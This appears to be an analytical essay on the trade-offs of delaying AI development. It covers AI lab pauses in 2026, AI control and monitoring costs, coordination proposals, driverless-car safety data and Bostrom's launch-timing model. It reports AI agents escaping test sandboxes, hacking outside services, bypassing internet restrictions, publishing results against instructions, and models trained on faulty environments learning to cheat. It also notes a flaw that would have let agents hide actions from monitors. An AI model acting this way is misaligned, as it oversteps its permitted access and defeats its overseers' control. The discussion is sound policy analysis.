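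Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it still has that lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. The first commitment resembles the leader's strategy in the race model, where the leading team takes as much time for safety as its lead allows, and no more.

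Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival. The race model gives the highest risk in that case, because a developer that is barely ahead can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead. Anthropic wrote in February that the problem of a careful developer pausing while careless ones carried on had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage.

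A developer's confidence in its own safety work can add to the pressure to proceed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which players disagree about whose AI would be more dangerous. A company that thinks its own AI is the safest has an extra reason to finish first, and several companies can believe this about their own AI at the same time.

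### The pauses of 2026

Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work that they could have continued. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the internet restrictions on its training and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

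The table is based mainly on the companies' own accounts.

| What the developer held back | Trigger | Length | What could continue | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a model for very long tasks | The model got around limits on its access | Not published | Use of other models | Limited internal use with monitoring, by July |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The Hugging Face incident and early signs of a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks | Work that met new security rules | Training under stricter controls |
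| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | The large run, but not some smaller experiments |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | The incidents involving Claude | Several weeks | Lower-risk training | Most of the training by 31 August |
| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models | The same | Not published | Other tests | Internal and outside tests by 31 August |
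| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | The September incident | 11 days | Less capable models, and use without tools | Training and internal use from 1 October |

The new model was Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

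OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's release because the model might be able to carry out serious cyber attacks on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of that danger. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had this ability but judged its safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking skills. The public part of the delay lasted 25 days.

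The September pause covered more of the company's work. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that could have let other agents escape, so the pause led to more than a repair of the original fault. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before training restarted.

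OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a planned release loses sales, or at least postpones them, whereas a company can make up for 11 lost days of training. This decision is therefore better evidence than the short pauses are that safety can outweigh the cost of delay.

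### How much the pauses count against the race model

The race model predicts that developers will take fewer precautions than they would without rivals, not that they will take none, so a few weeks of partial pauses is consistent with it. OpenAI's two training pauses with known dates add up to 25 days, about 7% of a year. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival could pause for that long and still be ahead.

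The simple two-firm game is less accurate, because it predicts that a firm will not slow down alone. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, when falling behind would be especially damaging. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also disclosed a pause, so it was less of an exception than it had seemed.

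Pausing also benefited OpenAI itself. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The company was weighing the cost of delay against its own losses as well as harm to outsiders, much like Knight Capital or an army that shoots down its own aircraft. These pauses therefore don't show what a developer would do if nearly all the harm fell on others.

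Most of them also came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic is the main exception. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. In April, three months before it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, such as tasks that rewarded cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

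Anthropic believes this checking prevented worse behaviour. In an experiment, the company trained one model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, that model attacked other systems to complete its tasks much more readily than Anthropic's released models did. Anthropic ran the test itself, but the result suggests that a month of checking can do more for safety than a month of watching a model that has already learned to cheat.

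### What it costs to supervise research agents

Developers have moved from approving an agent's individual actions towards monitoring its work as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why, with the example of a model that can work on one problem for days. The model sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a restriction. In one case, it published a result outside the company although its instructions were to post it only internally.

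OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole course of its work. The monitor can stop a session for the user to review, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks. All of this is OpenAI's own assessment, and it gave no detection rates or false alarm rates.

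This kind of supervision uses computing power even when it causes no waiting. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If computing power were the only limit, ten months of research would take twelve. The delay should be smaller than that, because the 20% doesn't apply to all of a company's computing, and researchers also spend time planning experiments and discussing results. But a rival that monitored nothing could use that computing power for more experiments.

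People still do much more than stop dangerous actions. OpenAI reported in September, according to Help Net Security, that over half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The figure doesn't show whether people corrected mistakes, supplied missing information or prevented harm. But it suggests that many of these tasks would have failed without them, so their time wasn't spent only on safety. As agents improve, they should need less help, and the time people spend purely on safety will then be a more noticeable delay.

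The most visible cost of delay comes from stopping a suspicious run. Suppose a half-hour stop wastes $50,000 of computing but, if the alarm is genuine, prevents an escape that would cost the developer $5 million. Stopping is worthwhile for the developer if more than one alarm in 100 is genuine. If an escape would also cost outsiders $5 million, stopping is worthwhile for society if more than one in 200 is genuine. If the rate is between those two figures, a developer that counts only its own losses would let the run continue even though society would benefit from stopping it.

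Since August, OpenAI's rule has been that staff should stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. Fortune (2026) describes the stop as automatic and reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool. In September, OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alarm. A person on the loop had noticed the problem but acted too slowly to prevent the agent's later questions to the chatbot.

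Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own reviews. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer. The company relies on isolation or auto mode's classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents, and checks the actions of most other advanced internal agents only afterwards.

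### Proposals to slow everyone at once

A shared slowdown would remove the part of the cost of delay that comes from competition. In the race between Teams A and B with enmity of 1, both teams could agree to take every precaution. A would still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to zero. But if B secretly cut its safety to 0.69, it would finish first and have a 69% chance of success, instead of getting nothing. So A's willingness to sign depends on whether it can check what B is doing.

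Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* explains, he wants AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The news agency ANI reports that he proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of their progress.
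3. Governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. This step is the easiest for a company to take alone because it causes little delay. It would also make the other steps more credible, because each company could learn whether its rivals had slowed down.

On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review with such access had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. A pause may be simpler to verify than a safety standard, because it is probably easier to confirm that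 a large training run has stopped than to confirm that a company's safeguards work.

An earlier letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also calls for more coordination. Axios describes it as coming from all the leading AI companies, while Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed. The difference matters because employees can put pressure on a company but cannot commit it to a slower pace. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Making it lawful is difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

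Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, without setting the length of the delay in advance. This would avoid holding back a model that is already safe. But companies with the weakest safeguards would wait the longest, so they would have the most reason to refuse.

Even a slowdown that everyone obeyed would leave the absolute cost of waiting, such as deaths from diseases that better AI might cure.

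### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reports. He is partly right, because OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work without an agreement. But the pauses with known dates lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI's July pause came too late for Hugging Face. Anthropic also gave up its more demanding pledge because it could not rely on rivals to do the same. Companies acting separately may pause long enough for short repairs, but not when safety research needs a year.

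President Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His administration objects to regulation because of the risk of losing ground to competitors, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). If a Chinese developer were close behind, a long pause under an agreement that covered only American companies could give it the lead without making the world any safer. The objection is weaker against a short pause, or against an agreement that includes China and that both sides can verify.

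*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the same reasoning could lead officials to accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse. The danger grows when several countries reason this way. If two countries each took a separate 10% risk, there would be a 19% chance that at least one lost control. Racing would also encourage secrecy, making it harder for either country to know how far ahead the other was and whether it could slow down without falling behind.

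So far, the US government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The auditors could help to verify a future pause, but the accord is not legally enforceable, and a company that thought its terms slowed it down too much could drop them, as Anthropic dropped its pledge in February.

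## Driverless cars and the deaths that waiting may cost

Deaths caused by delay are easier to estimate for driverless cars than for a pause in AI development, because nobody knows what more capable AI would cure or when. Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and cars that crash less often than human drivers would prevent some of those deaths. If regulators hold such cars back until they are nearly perfect, people will die in crashes that earlier, imperfect cars would have avoided. Most of this cost of delay is absolute, as with the cancer cure.

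### Launching at 10% safer or waiting

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares two policies. One allows the sale of driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. They examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people switch to the cars and how quickly the cars improve. The early launch saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In many cases the long-run difference was more than half a million lives.

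RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

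A simplified calculation shows why the late cars save only about half as many lives. If there would be 40,000 deaths a year without driverless cars, and both adoption and safety rise in a straight line, the early launch saves 840,000 lives by 2070 and the late one saves 432,000, a ratio close to RAND's. (RAND's totals are higher partly because it expects people to drive more.) Only 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still less than 90% safer. The early years matter mainly because adoption and learning begin sooner.

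In this example, earlier adoption saves more lives than faster learning. If testing alone made the cars 90% safer by 2035, and they went on sale then, they would save 576,000 lives. Faster learning accounts for 144,000 of the 408,000 lives in the gap, and earlier adoption accounts for the other 264,000. Waiting would save as many lives as launching early only if testing improved the cars as fast as road use does and buyers adopted them in about 12 years instead of 30. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible.

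Early launch came out ahead in every long-run comparison, but those comparisons depend on the researchers' inputs to the model. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. They do not list a public backlash as an input, although a user could represent one as slower adoption. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could bring the industry to a halt, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly safer and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of the self-driving car company Nuro and said he had no influence on the work.

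### How long a backlash would have to last

Suppose automated cars do a fifth of US driving, which would otherwise account for 8,000 of the country's 40,000 road deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 800 deaths a year, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent 7,200. If the 90% safer cars are ten years away, launching the 10% safer cars now would save 8,000 lives in the meantime. But if crashes in those years cause a backlash that delays the safer cars, each year of delay would mean 7,200 deaths that those cars would have prevented, so a delay of about 13 months would cancel the early gain.

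The figure of 40,000 may be slightly high, because preliminary estimates cited by the National Safety Council put 2025 deaths at their lowest since 2019. A lower figure would reduce the gain and the loss by the same proportion, so the answer would still be 13 months.

If the backlash has only a one in four chance of happening, it would have to last almost four and a half years before early launch led to more deaths on average than it prevented. If experience on the road brings the safer cars forward by one year, early launch saves 14,400 lives, and even a backlash that was certain to happen would have to last two years to cancel that gain.

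On the other hand, a backlash is likely if the cars are only 10% safer than human drivers. If they did a fifth of the driving, their crashes would still kill about 7,200 people a year, or nearly 20 a day. Newspapers could name those people, while nobody would know which 800 the cars had saved that year.

The calculation also assumes that the cars replace average drivers, and the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Suppose the first users would have driven 20% more safely than average. They would have caused 6,400 deaths a year, so moving them into cars that are only 10% safer than average would add 800 deaths. A robotaxi service that mainly took drunk people home would prevent many more deaths per mile than the calculation suggests.

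### Cruise's crash and its dealings with regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), faced a backlash after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The human driver fled. According to findings Cruise published, the car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged her about 20 feet, and she was seriously injured.

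Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time staff met federal, state and city officials the day after it happened. Staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) reports that Cruise later admitted giving the federal road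 safety regulator a false record to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver, which would have put a human back in a supervising role. Cruise then stopped all its driving nationwide, and its chief executive and several other senior people left.

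GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, 14 months after the crash. It had put in more than $10 billion since 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*) and expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving (S&P Global, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*). Cruise had started to resume operations by then (Transport Topics, *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*), and GM attributed its decision to the time and money the business needed and to an increasingly competitive market. The crash probably still contributed, because Cruise lost a year while its main rival was growing.

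### Whether rivals slowed down

That rival was Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Its mileage shows no sign of an industry-wide halt. The table combines totals from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo's own safety data.

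| End of | Total miles without a driver | Average per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 10.4 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 16.8 million |

Waymo might have grown even faster without the crash, but California suspended only Cruise, and the competition GM complained about came from companies that kept going. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that another rival, Amazon's Zoox, has since launched in Las Vegas.

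Fewer people would die if one company shut down than if all driverless cars were halted. If Cruise would have supplied half of the safer cars in the earlier example, and nobody replaced it, 3,600 more people would die each year, and those deaths would cancel out the early gain after about 27 months. If Waymo carried Cruise's passengers instead, there would be few extra deaths.

The Cruise case is still weak evidence about what the public would accept from cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. It involved one serious injury, which is very different from 20 deaths a day. Regulators objected to Cruise's account of the crash as well as the crash itself, so more openness might have shortened the suspension.

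### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The next table gives approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on those counts and account only for chance variation.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range |
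|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data. Its staff have also published a peer-reviewed version of the analysis covering the first 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* found the largest improvement at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

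The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a US road safety institute. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though it drove few miles there. Deciding what a person would have reported takes judgement, but the injury result is very close to Waymo's own.

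Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that 45% of Waymo's reported crashes involve no passengers, so there is often nobody in the car who could be hurt, according to The Verge Today. That could explain some of the reduction, but not the 93% fall in crashes that injure pedestrians. The group also notes that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) implies that a type of crash can make up a larger share simply because other types have fallen further. In Waymo's injury data, rear-end crashes fell by 48%, yet their share rose from about 17% to 48%.

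The comparison has other limits. It leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The human drivers' cars are also older on average, but this seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

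Waymo cites the RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfect cars. But in its present cities, Waymo's cars already meet the stricter 75% standard when measured by injury crashes. They had met it by 7.1 million driverless miles, when their injury crash rate was at least 80% below the human rate. So most of the learning took place before wide deployment, in simulation and in cars with safety drivers. The reduction is about the same now, after 38 times as many miles, though Waymo has since entered new cities and changed its methods. This weakens Kalra and Groves's argument from learning, but the larger part of their result, the head start in adoption, still holds.

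### Too few miles to judge deaths

The US fatal crash rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes in the miles Waymo has driven. With so few expected crashes, cars that halved the death rate could still look no safer than human drivers. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries.

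Showing that a car halves deaths would take roughly 1.3 billion miles of driving, and showing a 10% cut would take about 28 billion. No company could drive that far in tests, so a regulator could not apply RAND's 10% standard to deaths before launch. A regulator could detect a 10% fall in injury crashes after about 90 million miles, which Waymo now drives in less than six months, but would then have to assume that deaths fall along with injuries. That is likely but not certain, since a car could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still handle a rare high-speed one badly.

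Waymo has also tested its software on simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the simulations are.

### From safety drivers to remote help

A safety driver sits in an automated car and takes over if something goes wrong. The job can cause fatigue, just as approving a coding agent's commands can. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars makes drivers less attentive. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) predicted that cars without safety drivers would take at least a decade to become widespread, and that companies would need people to manage them remotely.

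Waymo's remote staff do not drive the cars. When a car meets something unusual, its software can request information from them but keeps control of the driving. The wait may annoy a passenger, but a safely stopped car is rarely dangerous. The arrangement works less well when the software makes a mistake with high confidence, because it then doesn't request help. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's car had already mislabelled the collision and begun to pull over, and investigators never established exactly what Cruise's remote team saw that evening.

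There are no good public figures on how many cars each remote worker covers or how much companies save by using them instead of safety drivers. Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour and a car averages 15 miles an hour. A safety driver then adds $1.67 in costs per mile, while a remote worker who covers 20 cars adds 8 cents. Over the 4 million miles that Waymo reports each week, the difference is about $6.3 million. A company that kept its safety drivers would struggle to match the fares of a rival that had removed them, so it has a commercial reason to remove them even if the cars are no safer without them.

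### Why early mistakes are easier to accept here

A car crash usually harms a few people, and the company can repair the fault before it harms many more. Cruise updated its software and issued a recall the month after its crash. Companies can also expand one city at a time.

The whole fleet may share a fault, but crash reports would reveal a serious one fairly soon. If a bad update doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, there would be about 21 injury crashes in four weeks instead of 11, enough for the company to notice and withdraw the update. The ten or so extra crashes would do serious but limited harm, unlike a failed launch of superintelligence, which might do irreversible harm.

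Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far the cars have driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, but this comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do. Until the other companies publish their mileage, the case for early deployment depends on Waymo's record, and regulators can learn little from it about a competitor with different software.

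### People who did not choose the risk

Driverless cars can harm pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take the risk. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged had no say in the company's decision to remove its safety drivers. This harm is external, and a fall in total deaths does not settle whether it is fair. Suppose the 8,000 deaths in the earlier example consist of 6,500 people in vehicles and 1,500 pedestrians. A switch to driverless cars could cut deaths in vehicles to 5,500 but raise pedestrian deaths to 1,700. It would save 800 lives overall, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

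Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have not shifted risk in this way. Injury crashes are down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Keeping driverless cars off the road would leave pedestrians with a larger risk from human drivers, which they didn't choose either.

Some people will still be hurt in crashes that a human driver would have avoided, and nobody can ask every pedestrian for permission. Regulators give permission on the public's behalf, but they can do this properly only if companies tell them what has gone wrong. Cruise's silence about the dragging did harm beyond the crash itself, because officials didn't know about the dragging when they were deciding whether its cars could stay on the road.

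## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If so, up to 62 million people would die for each year of delay who could otherwise have been saved, more than six times as many as die of cancer in a year. The loss is almost entirely absolute, as with the cancer cure.

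He weighs this against the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will, and the patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count people who might be born later. He left that analysis to future work, and many objections to the paper are about this choice.

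### Forty years or 1,400

The first model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes everyone's death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

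If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than the 40 years they could expect without superintelligence, as long as *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33%.

This average hides how extreme the gamble is. At a risk of 97%, life expectancy is 42 years, two more than without superintelligence, but that figure combines a 97% chance that everyone dies at once with a 3% chance that everyone lives for many centuries. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. In later discussion he denied that the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable, since it shows only the effect on life expectancy. He also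 warns in the paper that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to launch later, when superintelligence is safer.

### When waiting stops paying

Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces *P* at a rate of *k* a year. Waiting one more year gives a person two gains and one loss, each expressed below as a share of the 1,400-year life that a successful launch would bring.

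1. The launch becomes safer, which is worth *kP*.
2. The person lives one more ordinary year, which is worth 1/1,400, or *m*₁.
3. The person may die before the launch. The chance of that is *m*₀, but it costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *m*₀(1 − *P*).

Waiting pays as long as *kP* + *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀(1 − *P*). The two are equal, and waiting stops paying, when

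*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Suppose *m*₀ is 0.025 (one death in 40 each year), *m*₁ is 0.0007, *k* is 0.1 and the risk starts at 50%. In the first year, waiting makes the launch 5 percentage points safer, against a loss of 1.25 points from the chance of dying before it, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the person has more to lose by dying early. The gain and the loss are equal, at about 2 points each, when the risk reaches 19% after about nine and a half years. Waiting until then raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

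Bostrom derives the same formula in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximizes expected life-years. He measures safety progress as the annual percentage fall in risk, and a fall of 10% corresponds to a *k* of 0.105. That gives a launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, after 9.4 years, which matches his main table. The table's wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year looks like a slip, because the formula gives about 31 years and the table gives the same 14.3 for a starting risk of 80%. The other entries follow the formula.

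The next table shows how the wait depends on the speed of safety progress when the risk starts at 50%.

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the longest waits are best when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, a year of waiting removes too little risk to make up for the people who die in that year, so launching immediately is best. If it is very fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough that waiting longer isn't worthwhile. A short wait can therefore mean either that the launch is safe or that research is doing little to make it safer. When research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch despite a 50%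 chance of killing everyone.

The model probably overstates how many people would die in the early years of waiting. At a death rate of 2.5%, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, over three times the actual number. The estimate is too high because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate of about 0.78%, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the risk fell to 6.6%, after about 20 years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they get older, so the best launch date for them is between 9.5 and 20 years from now.

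### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom then adds several refinements. The table shows their effect when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column is calculated from its formulas.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
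|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 97% |
| Future years count for less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 72% |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before | 8.4 years | 61% |

Discounting future years of life changes the wait before launch by only two years but cuts the tolerable risk by more than half. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 years are worth about 18. The life people could gain is then worth less than twice as much as the life they already have, instead of 35 times as much. If safety research made no progress, someone who did not discount the future would accept a 50% risk immediately, while someone who discounted it at 3% would never accept it.

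The better life would be after launch, the shorter the optimal wait. But at these settings the optimal wait never falls below about three and a half years, because waiting improves the odds of reaching that life.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Under the basic rule, with a starting risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.1, someone who expects to live another five years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait 13 years. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a society which gives priority to the worst off should therefore launch earlier than would be best on average.

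This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have most to lose from a failed launch, and the best wait would be considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can infer little from it about how they would weigh a few more centuries of life against their grandchildren's lives.

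### Fast development, then a pause

In the model so far, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will make the fastest progress on safety just after the first AGI exists, when they can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress would then slow as the easier problems ran out. The table shows one of his scenarios, in which AGI is five years away.

| Period | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
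|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
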